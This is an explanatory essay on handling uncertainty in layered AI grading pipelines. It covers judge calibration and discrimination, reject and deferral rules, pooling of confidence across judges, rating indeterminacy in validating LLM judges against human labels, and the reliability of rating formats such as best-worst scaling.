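# Where uncertainty should sit in layered AI oversight and grading pipelines

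## Layers, confidence and the cost of abstaining

Developers usually grade an AI system's output in several steps, because there is too much of it for people to read and no automatic grader is reliable enough to work alone. In a grading pipeline, human raters label some examples, software scores the rest, people check some of the scores, and somebody acts on the result. Each step, or layer, receives items or scores and passes on a result. Doubtful cases turn up at every layer, and most of them eventually have to become decisions, since a company either releases a model or holds it back, and a filter either blocks an answer or lets it through. Before that point, the designer can make a layer commit, which means giving one definite verdict with no confidence attached and no option to pass, or let it leave the case partly open for a later layer to settle.

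### What each layer can pass on

A typical pipeline starts with human raters, who label sample outputs. Developers use the labels to build an automatic grader and later check it. The grader may be a reward model, which developers train on people's preferences so that its score can steer another model's training. Or it may be a judge, a language model prompted to grade an output or compare two. A reviewer, usually a person but sometimes a larger model, then sees only a fraction of the items. The last layer is the action: ship, block, train or report. Online platforms worked this way before language models served as judges. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

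The rating form determines how much of a rater's doubt is recorded. A forced choice makes the rater pick one option, even when two look equally good. A graded label is one of three or more ordered levels, or a number on a scale. A soft label gives a probability for each option. A response set lists every option the rater considers reasonable.

A judge can likewise return a bare verdict, a verdict with a confidence, or a score, or it can abstain, which means giving no verdict. Escalating an item means passing it to a later, usually more expensive layer. Abstaining does not always lead to escalation, because an item without a verdict may drop out of the data instead. Even the final action can keep some uncertainty if it is a published score with an error bar, but not if it is a decision to block.

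### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a judge's confidence scores are. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a judge gives 1,000 verdicts at 80% confidence and about 800 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones, even if the percentages themselves are too high or too low.

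Suppose a judge marks 100 answers as correct or incorrect. It gives 99% confidence to 60 of its verdicts, and 57 of those are right. It gives 90% confidence to the other 40, and only 20 of those are right. The judge is poorly calibrated, because its confidence levels imply about five errors and it made 23. But they are still useful, because a developer who keeps only the 99% verdicts has 60 verdicts with three errors. Coverage (the share of items on which a layer gives a verdict) falls from 100% to 60%, and selective risk (the error rate among those items) falls from 23% to 5%. A second judge that is also right 77 times in 100 but gives 77% confidence to every verdict is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help a developer choose which verdicts to check.

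Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of verdicts grouped by confidence. They commonly measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The overconfident judge above has a calibration error of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.80. The judge that always reports 77% has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

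With real judges too, two confidence signals can be about equally well calibrated but differ in how well they separate good verdicts from bad. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo, by now an old model, choose the better of two summaries, and compared its choices with the majority of human annotators. They measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to the label it chose, and by the number it wrote when asked how sure it was. Both signals were overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.196 for the label probability and 0.194 for the written number. But the label probability had an AUROC of 0.731, while the written number, at 0.548, barely separated good verdicts from bad (0.5 is chance). A team that compared only calibration would have seen almost no difference between the two signals, and might have picked the written number.

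Poor calibration is also easier to fix. With enough labelled examples, a developer can learn that a judge is right 95% of the time when it reports 99% confidence and 50% of the time when it reports 90%, and adjust its scores to match. If a judge reports 77% for every item, no such adjustment can make its scores vary with the item.

### Chow's rule

Abstaining also carries a loss, since somebody has to deal with the item or do without it. Chow's classic pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the best possible rule for rejecting items. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the rule as finding the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstaining if that loss is higher than the loss from abstaining. If every error has a loss of 100 and abstaining has a loss of 8, a system should abstain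 whenever its chance of error is above 8%.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) work through the yes-or-no case in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. Suppose abstaining is penalised a fifth as heavily as an error. The system should answer "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. They point out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. In a pipeline, this favours commitment when one judge's verdict leads straight to an action and the penalties are known in advance, because passing on the exact probability then gains nothing. The case for passing it on depends on what later layers can do with it.

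The rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that tested its method on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities. A developer who wants the best 60% of a judge's verdicts needs only a good ranking, but one who wants to compare an 8% chance of error with the cost of a review needs verdicts with that estimate to be wrong about 8% of the time.

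Chow's solution also assumed full knowledge of the underlying distributions. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied systems that have to learn from examples. They adopted the name "selective classification" and described the subject as a trade-off between risk and coverage. They asked how much a system could answer without any errors, given that some perfect classifier exists. Their strategy answers only where all the classifiers that fit the training examples agree. With a finite set of candidate classifiers, the guaranteed coverage rises towards 100% as examples accumulate, but for linear classifiers some distributions force any error-free system to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They left the network unchanged and searched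 for a confidence threshold that would hold its error rate below a chosen target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a network with about 93.5% accuracy could keep to a 1% error rate while answering on more than 78% of the images. Their method needs a confidence score that ranks the images well, but the score need not be a true probability. The same two researchers then trained a network and its reject option together in *SelectiveNet* (2019). Work on statistical guarantees for such thresholds continues, for instance in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026).

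Geifman and El-Yaniv set an error target because costs are often hard to specify, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of strategy is optimal whether a designer fixes a cost for abstaining, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage: order the items by expected loss and abstain on those above a threshold. Items exactly on the threshold may need a random draw. An argument made in terms of costs therefore also applies to a team that has only a review quota.

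### The same rule with a reviewer behind it

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to abstaining. In a pipeline, the item goes to a reviewer who can also make mistakes, so the layered rule is to escalate only when the judge's expected loss exceeds the cost of review plus the reviewer's expected loss on that item. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalent result for a cascade, a series of models in order of rising cost. The best policy calls the next model when that model's chance of being right on the item exceeds the current model's by more than the cost of the call. Chow's rule is the special case in which the next layer is never wrong. Mozannar and Sontag had earlier derived the same comparison for a human expert, without including a cost for the expert's time.

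Suppose again that an error costs 100 and a review costs 8. If the reviewer errs on 10% of items like the one being judged, escalating costs 8 + 10 = 18 on average, so it is worthwhile only when the judge's chance of error is above 18%. If the reviewer errs on 40% of such items, the threshold rises to 48%. On a two-way question, a calibrated judge that picks the likelier answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so escalating is worthwhile only when that chance is between 48% and 50%, and it saves at most 2 per item on average. With the better reviewer, it saves up to 32.

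The words "on that same item" matter most in practice, because items that are hard for a judge are often hard for people too. Suppose a reviewer errs on 10% of all items, but on 40% of the hardest tenth and just under 7% of the rest. A team that knows only the average will set its threshold for sending items up at 18%. If the judge has a 30% chance of error on a hard item, the team will therefore send it up, with an expected loss of 48, when keeping the judge's verdict would have an expected loss of 30.

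Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers. They paired a small general model with a larger one trained on every dog picture in the training set but few other pictures. Deferral by low confidence sent the larger model many kinds of images that it could not classify. A policy that also used the larger model's confidence sent it dogs, and accuracy rose. In another experiment, they gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Both models were then close to guessing on those classes, so deferral by confidence used up deferrals on those images without any benefit.

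In practice, the judge has to estimate the reviewer's chance of success without calling the reviewer. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict, from the first model's output alone, whether deferring would turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains its deferral step on the same target. Jitkrittum's network learned not to defer images that neither model could classify. But when the second model's errors couldn't be predicted from the first model's output, the network overfitted its training data and lost its advantage on new images. Where the second layer is about equally reliable on everything, using the first model's confidence alone works just as well.

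### What early commitment destroys

Applying a threshold to one judge's confidence loses nothing if the verdict leads directly to an action, but it can lose a lot if another layer combines that verdict with others.

Suppose three calibrated judges each estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Two say 0.55 and one says 0.05. Half of all answers in the batch are correct, so the prior odds are even, and the judges' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. If each judge has to commit, the vote is two to one for "correct". If they pass on their probabilities instead, the next layer can convert them to odds and multiply. A probability of 0.55 is odds of 11 to 9, and 0.05 is odds of 1 to 19. The product is 121 to 1,539, or a probability of about 7%, so the majority vote is wrong in about 93% of such cases.

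With the costs from the earlier example, acting on the vote has an expected cost of about 93, compared with about 7 for rejecting the answer on the pooled estimate. Sending the item to review because the vote is split costs 18, even with the better reviewer. Averaging the three probabilities is a poor substitute for pooling the odds. It gives 38%, which favors the right verdict but is uncertain enough that the item would go to a reviewer anyway.

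Abstention can do better than a forced verdict here. If the judges abstain whenever they are less than 80% sure, the two less confident judges drop out and the confident "incorrect" becomes the result. In other cases abstention discards useful evidence. Five independent judges who each put the probability at 70% would all abstain under the same policy, although their combined estimate is nearly 99%. A later layer can always turn a probability into a verdict or a blank, but it can't recover the probability from either.

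Multiplying odds depends heavily on calibration. If answers that the third judge scores at 0.05 were correct 40% of the time, the true combined probability would be almost exactly 50%, and the confident rejection would be wrong about half the time. Independence matters as much, since judges that make the same errors supply less evidence than their number suggests. A pipeline that passes on unchecked probabilities may perform worse than one that counts votes.

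### Kinds of uncertainty

So far a 50% chance of error has been just a number. What a later layer can do about it depends on the cause.

Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty is uncertainty that more knowledge or a better judge could remove. A judge may not know whether an obscure album came out in 1974 or 1975, but a search will probably find the answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a judge for factual questions that gives a verdict from memory if its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise it searches the web and grades the answer again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. On a set of trivia questions, with a tolerated error rate of 20%, one judge model settled about 45% of the items without a search. Across the tests, the search step let judges give verdicts on substantially more items than memory alone. The design flags items the judge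 abstains on for human review, but the experiments had no human reviewers and left those items out, so they tested abstention without escalation.

Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains because the item is a close call or because people differ. Suppose a judge has to predict which of two jokes a randomly chosen user will prefer, and users divide 52 to 48. Even a judge with complete information about the jokes will be wrong 48% of the time. The best reviewer will be too, so escalating only raises the expected cost, from 48 to 56. The judge can usefully pass on the split, perhaps as a soft label. If the pipeline needs a single winner, the judge may as well pick one.

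The boundary between the two depends on what information the observer has. Mozannar and Sontag note that a human expert may have information that privacy rules keep from the model. For example, a doctor who has the patient's history can settle a scan when software with only the image can do no better than guess. Escalating the scan to the doctor would help even though further analysis by the software would not.

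Indeterminate items, for which the instructions allow more than one correct rating, are a different problem. Suppose raters must mark whether an answer is "helpful", and the answer is accurate but curt. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean that it solves the problem marks yes, while one who takes it to mean that a user would come away satisfied marks no. Both have followed the instructions. More evidence about the answer will not settle the matter, and the cost rule cannot be applied, because it needs a chance of error and nobody has defined what an error would be. A reviewer's verdict will reflect only that reviewer's reading of "helpful". Either somebody has to rewrite the instructions, or the raters have to record a response set in which both options count as right.

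A judge's report of "50%" could come from any of these causes, so the next layer can't tell from the number alone whether to search, record a split or send the instructions back to their author.

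## Toxicity ratings: one forced label or every reasonable label

Before a team uses an LLM judge, it usually checks the judge against people. Several raters label the same few hundred outputs, the team reduces their labels to one "gold" label per output, and it picks the judge that matches the gold labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this check can lead the team to pick the wrong judge, because the rating form makes people give one answer even when they think two are right. They tested this on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges picked for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges picked by a method that uses response sets, which contain every label a rater considers reasonable.

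They call the problem of indeterminate items rating indeterminacy. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, traces it to ambiguity, when an item lacks context, and vagueness, when the concept isn't properly defined. Suppose a rater has to say whether the comment "Great job, genius" is toxic. Without the rest of the thread, the rater can't tell praise from sarcasm, which is ambiguity. Even a rater who knows it is sarcasm may not know whether mild sarcasm counts as toxic, which is vagueness. In either case, a single rater can find both answers reasonable, so this differs from two raters disagreeing.

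Checking judges against gold labels is very common. The first version of the paper lists 14 earlier works that scored judges by hit rate, the share of items on which the judge's top label matches the raters' top label. One of these is Jung and colleagues' study of GPT-4-turbo's confidence.

### From response sets to forced choices

Guerdan and colleagues model a forced choice in two stages. A rater first settles on a response set, and then, if the set holds more than one option, picks one of them. On a yes-or-no question there are three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", and both. The symbol θ stands for the share of raters who hold each set, and O for the share who choose each option on the form. A table of probabilities, F, links the two. For each response set, it gives the chance that a rater who holds that set will pick each option. The relation is O = Fθ. Written out for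 a yes-or-no question, with f as the chance that a rater who accepts both answers says "yes", it becomes:

- share choosing "yes" = share holding only "yes" + f × share holding both
- share choosing "no" = share holding only "no" + (1 − f) × share holding both

Suppose raters must mark two comments as toxic or not. On the first, which is divisive, half the raters accept only "yes" and half accept only "no". On the second, which is ambiguous, every rater finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. Forced-choice ratings come out at 50% "yes" for both comments, but 50% of raters accept "yes" for the divisive comment and 100% accept it for the ambiguous one. A mix of the two cases can produce the same ratings. If 30% of raters accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no" and 40% accept both and pick at random, the ratings are again 50% "yes", although 70% of raters accept "yes".

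More raters would not help, because they would only measure the 50% more precisely. Knowing f would not be enough either. The shares of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%, so the two equations amount to one, while θ has two free numbers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, θ can be worked out from O if and only if there are as many options as response sets. The proof relies on the column of F for raters who hold both answers being a weighted average of the columns for "only yes" and "only no". Replacing those raters with a suitable mix of raters who hold only one answer would therefore produce identical votes. The gap between the number of options and the number of response sets widens quickly as a scale gets finer, with three options allowing seven response sets and five allowing 31.

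The simple remedy for a yes-or-no question is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each of the three response sets then has its own option. The divisive comment gets 50% "yes" and 50% "no", while the ambiguous one gets 100% "maybe". Guerdan and colleagues call such a task fully specified, and their simulations indicate that full specification can also reduce the number of ratings each item needs. It might do so by removing random variation. If ten raters each answer "yes" or "no" to the ambiguous comment as if by coin toss, they will split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and the comment will look as if it leans one way. With a "maybe" option, all ten give the same answer.

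Defining "maybe" for raters matters as much as offering it. Without a definition, some raters will use it for "both fit" and others for "I don't know", a problem shared by "unsure" options in other rating formats. One extra option is enough only for a two-way question. A five-level scale would need 26 more, one for each combination of two or more levels, so a team that wants to keep the scale has to let raters tick several levels instead.

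### Four ways to combine the ratings

A team has to turn its raters' answers into something it can compare with a judge's. Suppose that 20% of raters accept only "yes" for an item, 50% accept only "no", and 30% accept both and choose evenly between them when forced. The same opinions produce four different records:

| Aggregation | What it keeps | Record for "yes", "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | The option most raters chose | 0, 1 |
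| Soft label | The share choosing each option | 0.35, 0.65 |
| Hard response set | Every option that at least half of raters accept | 1, 1 |
| Soft response set | The share accepting each option | 0.5, 0.8 |

Teams compare hard labels by hit rate, or by statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. They compare soft labels by measures of distance between probability distributions, such as KL divergence. For soft response sets, whose shares can add up to more than 1, Guerdan and colleagues use mean squared error (MSE). They square the difference between the judge's and the raters' acceptance shares for each option, then average over items.

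Soft labels preserve disagreement between raters, and many researchers who study such disagreement recommend them. But a soft label built from forced choices is still O, not θ, so it is the same for the divisive comment and the ambiguous one. Each rater's own uncertainty was lost when the form required a single label.

The case for keeping that uncertainty is that different users of a judge will want to resolve it differently. A moderator may want to block any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a researcher who needs clear-cut examples of abuse may want to leave out comments that are toxic only on some readings. If raters have to pick one label, they make that choice for both users. With response sets, raters pass their uncertainty on to the user, who sets a threshold, τ, and treats an item as toxic if at least that share of raters accepts "toxic" for it.

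Guerdan and colleagues apply this threshold in two tests of a judge's usefulness. One is content filtering, which scores the judge by how often its ratings and the human ratings lead to the same decision to allow or suppress an item. With τ at 0.75, the filter suppresses the ambiguous comment and allows the divisive one, a distinction that no threshold on forced-choice votes could make.

The other test is prevalence estimation, which means estimating what share of a system's outputs have some property. Developers need this to measure how often attacks on a model succeed, or how often one model's answers beat another's. The score is the judge's estimate minus the human one. A judge can do well on prevalence and badly on filtering, because marking ten harmless comments toxic and ten toxic comments harmless leaves the total number marked toxic unchanged.

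### How tie-breaking habits can reverse a ranking

A judge can agree with raters less often than another judge does, even if it doesn't misread any comments. Suppose raters label 100 comments. They agree that 50 are harmless and 20 are toxic, and every rater finds both labels reasonable for the remaining 30. If they must choose one label, they give the commenters the benefit of the doubt and mark all 30 "not toxic".

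A team is choosing between two judges. The strict judge accepts the same labels as the raters on every comment, but when forced to choose one, it marks doubtful comments "toxic". It therefore matches the human labels on only 70 comments. The lenient judge accepts only "not toxic" for the 30 doubtful comments and marks five of the 20 toxic comments "not toxic". It matches the human labels on 95 comments, so the team will pick it if they select by agreement.

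The team then uses its judge to suppress every comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic. According to the raters' response sets, 50 comments meet that threshold. The strict judge, asked for every reasonable label, suppresses those 50. The lenient judge suppresses 15, so its decisions match the raters' on 65 of the 100 comments, and it estimates the prevalence of toxicity at 15% instead of the correct 50%. The forced labels reversed the ranking only because the raters and the strict judge broke ties in opposite directions on the same 30 comments. If the raters had also broken ties towards "toxic", the strict judge would have matched them on all 100 forced labels and ranked first.

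Guerdan and colleagues show that a forced-choice measure is guaranteed to rank judges in the same order as a response-set measure only if the two measures always rise and fall together, which they say is rarely true in practice.

Real models differ in these habits. The researchers summarise a habit by β, the share of a rater's forced negative labels for which it would also accept the positive label. They can measure β by asking a model both for one label and for every reasonable label. In an August 2025 version of the paper, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges rating whether summaries were fluent. In the first version, which covered only toxicity, β was 0.44 for Mistral Small, 0.32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So when Mistral Small answered "not toxic" under a forced choice, it would also have listed "toxic" as a reasonable answer 44% of the time.

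### The experiments

The 11 tasks came from existing datasets with at least three human ratings per item. One task asked how toxic a public comment was, and three asked whether one sentence followed from another. Four concerned the quality of summaries, one their factual accuracy, and two the quality of replies in conversations. The number of raters per item ranged from three for the conversations to 100 for the sentence pairs. The researchers took about 200 items from each dataset and gave each item to each model ten times in each format. One prompt told the model to select the one option that best applied, and the other told it to select all that "could reasonably apply".

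Raters had scored the four aspects of summary quality from 1 to 5. That scale allows 31 response sets, far too many to estimate from eight ratings per item, so the researchers counted a score of 4 or 5 as "yes" and anything lower as "no". Their framework doesn't cover continuous scales, such as a factuality score from 1 to 100.

The August version tested eight models, and its worst loss, 30%, came from the toxicity task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the forced-choice labels, but it was 30% worse than Mistral Small at making the same filtering decisions as people. Mistral Small was the best of the eight at this, though it ranked seventh on agreement with forced-choice labels. The conference version tested nine models and gives the final figure for the worst loss as 31%. According to the notes that Guerdan and colleagues published with their code, the best judge in their toxicity-style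 comparison of the two methods was OpenAI's o3-mini, which forced-choice validation ranked fourth. All these models are now old, so their order is no guide to choosing a judge today.

The loss varied a lot between tasks. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, Cohen's kappa picked the same judge as the prevalence test. On summary fluency, one version of KL divergence picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. That choice added 0.28 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was true even assuming the human raters had no hidden second answers, because the judges' own forced choices differed from their response sets.

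Across all the tasks in the August version, hard-label measures picked worse judges even when the assumed β for humans was small. The best soft-label measure stayed close to the response-set method until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3, and then fell behind. It is less clear which soft-label measure to use. KL divergence gives different results depending on the order of the distributions, and the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about which order works better. The notes with the code recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in both directions.

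### The missing human response sets

The human raters in these datasets were asked only for forced choices, not response sets. Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the response sets by assuming a value of β for people and varying it over the range they had measured in models. The losses of 30% and 31% therefore come from comparing real models with partly simulated human ratings.

On a yes-or-no task, if a share p of raters chose "toxic", the reconstructed share who would accept that label is p + β(1 − p). With β at 0.3, the acceptance share is 65% for a comment that half the raters marked toxic and 30% for one that nobody did. The 30% figure is hard to believe for a plainly friendly comment. It is that high because β is the same for every item in a task, whereas raters presumably have more second thoughts about borderline comments than about obvious ones.

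More importantly, because β is constant, any two comments with the same forced-choice vote also get the same acceptance share, so the simulated human data can't contain a pair like the divisive comment and the ambiguous one. With β at 0.3 and τ at 0.5, the human side of the filtering test simply suppresses any comment that at least 29% of raters marked toxic. The experiments show that a judge chosen by forced-choice agreement can be a poor choice once the user applies a different cut-off and asks the judge for every reasonable label. They don't measure how often real raters withhold a second answer, so the true losses could be smaller or larger.

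The best filter depends on the assumed value of β. In the first version, with five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best filter if β was zero, but at 0.3 Mistral Small overtook it and the loss from choosing Claude was 34.5%. The researchers argued that 0.3 was plausible because the two models closest to the human ratings both had a β above that. This is weak evidence, since a model can give ratings similar to people's without breaking ties the way people do.

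The toxicity sample also tends to produce large effects because, for the August version, the researchers deliberately chose comments on which raters had shown low agreement. A small change in the cut-off will move many such comments across it. In the first version, raising β from 0 to just 0.05 doubled the estimated prevalence of toxicity at a threshold of 0.5. By the formula above, that change lowers the cut-off only from 50% to about 47% of forced votes, so many comments must have been just below the original cut-off. The effect should be smaller for a moderator whose comments are mostly clear-cut.

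The model also treats raters as interchangeable. Two people with the same response set for an item must have the same chance of picking each option, so the model rules out a group where some raters habitually break ties towards "toxic" and others towards "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may violate this assumption. They also allow for careless mistakes, and according to the notes with their code, even hasty, error-prone response sets rank judges reliably. In their proof, however, errors leave the ranking intact only under certain conditions. The simulations met those conditions because the simulated judges' deviations were random and unrelated to the raters' errors. If raters and a weak judge both tend to miss sarcasm, the shared error could push that judge up the ranking.

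### Checking an existing dataset

According to the paper, response sets could require more thought from raters. The notes suggest that a yes-or-no task might instead be easier, because raters no longer have to agonise over a single choice. The researchers say the question needs more study.

A team with old forced-choice labels can avoid relabelling everything by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample, estimating how people translate one into the other, and applying the estimate to the rest. In the August version, this worked almost as well as having complete response sets. The sample was 100 paired ratings according to the main text, but 200 according to the appendix. The test favoured the method, though, because the simulated raters had the same constant β that it assumes. With real raters, it would be safer to include both borderline and obvious items in the sample and check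 whether β differs between them.

An easier first step is to recompute the ranking of judges under a range of values for β. If the same judge comes first for every value from 0 to 0.5, the missing response sets probably don't affect the choice of judge. If a different judge comes first at 0.1, the team needs to ask its raters what else they would have accepted.

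## Sentiment ratings: comparing items or scoring them

In the toxicity ratings, each rater gave a comment one label, and pooling the labels could not recover the second answers. But some kinds of forced choice can be combined into a detailed score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people to pick the most positive and the most negative of four terms. The pooled picks ranked the terms more consistently than numerical ratings did.

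### Four terms at a time

Twenty crowd workers scored each of 3,207 English terms from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and the researchers used the mean as the term's score. About half the terms were single words, and the rest were short phrases with a negation, a modal verb such as "might" or an adverb such as "very".

For best-worst scaling, the researchers drew random groups of four terms, with each term appearing in eight groups. Ten workers each picked the most positive and most negative term in every group. Each method used about 64,000 annotations, counting a worker's two picks from a group as one. The two picks settle five of the six comparisons within a group, all except the order of the middle two terms.

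A term's score is the share of its judgements in which workers picked it as most positive, minus the share in which they picked it as most negative. Each term appeared in 80 judgements, so a term picked as most positive 50 times and most negative twice scores 48/80, or 0.6. Workers never rated how positive a term was, but the pooled score can take 161 values. The mean of 20 ratings on a nine-point scale can also take 161 values, so the two final scales were equally fine-grained.

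Nobody knows a word's true positivity, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured split-half reliability. They divided the annotations at random into two halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings, then averaged the correlations over 100 splits. Best-worst scaling reached 0.98 and the rating scale 0.95. The gap was much wider for phrases with a negation, at 0.91 against 0.78, and wider still for the 83 positive phrases among them, such as "nothing wrong", at 0.79 against 0.17. Two groups of ten workers using the rating scale therefore ranked those 83 phrases in almost unrelated orders. The phrases probably differ little in positivity, which makes them hard to rank consistently, but that difficulty applied to both methods.

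Some of the noise came from raters using the scale inconsistently. They rated 180 of the terms twice, minutes to days apart, and gave a different score 37% of the time. When the two scores differed, they were 1.27 points apart on average. Ratings were less consistent when more time passed between them.

Counting annotations overstates the work that best-worst scaling saves, though, because each one requires a worker to read four terms. Best-worst scaling needed three annotations per term to reach a reliability of 0.95, while the rating scale needed ten. Those three annotations involve six picks and 12 readings per term, compared with ten scores and ten readings for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling therefore needs 70% fewer annotations and 40% fewer answers, but no less reading. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the mental effort of either task, so a team that pays by the hour should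 time its own raters before switching.

### Comparing without committing

In best-worst scaling, unlike on a rating scale, raters see several items together and choose among them instead of scoring them. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) reports experiments that help to separate the effects of these two differences. Some workers scored one item at a time from 0 to 100. Others ranked and scored five items on one screen, and the researchers computed one set of results from the order alone and another from the scores.

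Workers rated how common 150 verbs were and placed 150 political statements on a scale from very conservative to very liberal. The reference values were word counts for the verbs and averages of earlier human ratings for the statements. On both tasks, both sets of five-item results approached the reference values faster than single-item scoring did. Two rounds of side-by-side numerical scoring did about as well as three single ratings per verb, and four rounds did about as well as six single ratings per statement. Raters could keep giving numerical scores and still get this gain, though some of it may have come from the software, which chose similar items to show together.

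Using the order alone pulled the scores of two extreme statements toward the middle of the scale. The statement "democrats are corrupt" had a reference value of 0, the conservative end, and scored 7 using the numbers but 30 using the order. The statement "the republicans are useless" had a reference value of 100 and scored 92 using the numbers but 76 using the order. Comparisons show which item is higher but not how far either is from the end of the scale, so the order would not have revealed whether every statement in the set was liberal.

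Best-worst scores have the same weakness, since a mildly rude comment will look toxic in a set of friendly ones. That is harmless when a team only wants to rank outputs, but a filter needs a fixed cut-off. To set one, the team would have to add some items of known toxicity to the groups, or collect absolute ratings as well.

### What a yes-or-no label costs

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much information is lost when an analyst reduces a graded measure to two levels. Suppose two measures follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of r. If the analyst splits one of them into "high" and "low", the correlation is multiplied by

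h / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. At the median, p is 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the correlation falls to 0.798r. A cut one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves 16% of cases on one side, lowers it to 0.66r. Labels for rare properties, such as serious toxicity, will usually cut at least that far from the middle.

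The loss also makes real relationships harder to detect. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a standard significance test has a 78% chance of detecting it. After a median split the chance falls to 57%, the same as keeping the full scale but discarding 30 of the 80 cases. Splitting both measures at the median is about as bad as discarding 60% of the cases. Cohen noted that real data are never exactly normal and that the true multipliers may be 1% to 15% higher, which would make the losses somewhat smaller.

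A team that validates a judge against people can make the judge look worse without noticing, by splitting the human ratings at the median. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with the graded ratings, the same scores will have a correlation of about 0.48 with the split ratings.

### One rater or ten

Cohen's figures apply when an analyst discards grades already recorded. When several raters instead give each item a yes or no, averaging their votes restores some of the lost detail.

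Suppose the true positivity of a set of terms follows a normal curve, and each rater's impression is the truth plus a random error. Raters either report their impression as a number or say only whether it is above the midpoint. The table gives the correlation between the true positivity and the average of the raters' answers. "Large" errors vary as much as the terms' true positivity does, and "small" errors vary a quarter as much.

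| Errors | Answer | One rater | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Number | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Large | Yes or no | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Small | Number | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Small | Yes or no | 0.77 | 0.86 |

When errors are large, ten yes-or-no raters do about as well as four raters who give numbers. With only one rater, there are no other ratings to average, so a yes-or-no answer lowers the correlation by the full fifth that Cohen calculated.

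Ten careful yes-or-no raters (0.86) do slightly worse than ten careless ones (0.89). Careful raters nearly all answer alike. They say yes to both "good" and "wonderful", so both words score 100% and the votes don't show which is more positive. Careless raters sometimes say no to "good" but rarely to "wonderful", so the share of yes votes rises with the word's true positivity. Pooled yes-or-no votes therefore produce a fine-grained score only when raters' answers vary somewhat independently.

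Best-worst scaling produces graded scores because each term is compared with different terms from group to group. Even if every rater is careful, "good" wins against "okay" and loses to "wonderful". The method still needs many judgements per item. A team that can collect only one rating per item should ask for a number, while a team that can collect ten can use comparisons and calculate the degree from the pooled results.

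### How many points a scale needs

Raters who give a number need a scale they can use consistently. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of its service on 11 scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

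| Points on the scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest correlation | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with overall rating | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Consistency over time rose with the number of scale points up to about seven, stayed level up to ten and then fell slightly. The two-point scale was significantly less consistent than the scales with six to ten points, and the 101-point scale was significantly less consistent than those with eight or nine. The second row compares the sum of the five ratings with an overall score out of 100 that each person gave at the start. None of the differences in that row were statistically significant.

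Cutting the scale from nine points to two lowered the correlation with the overall rating by about 7%, much less than the 20% in Cohen's calculation. Pooling probably explains part of the difference, because even five two-way answers add up to a total with six possible values.

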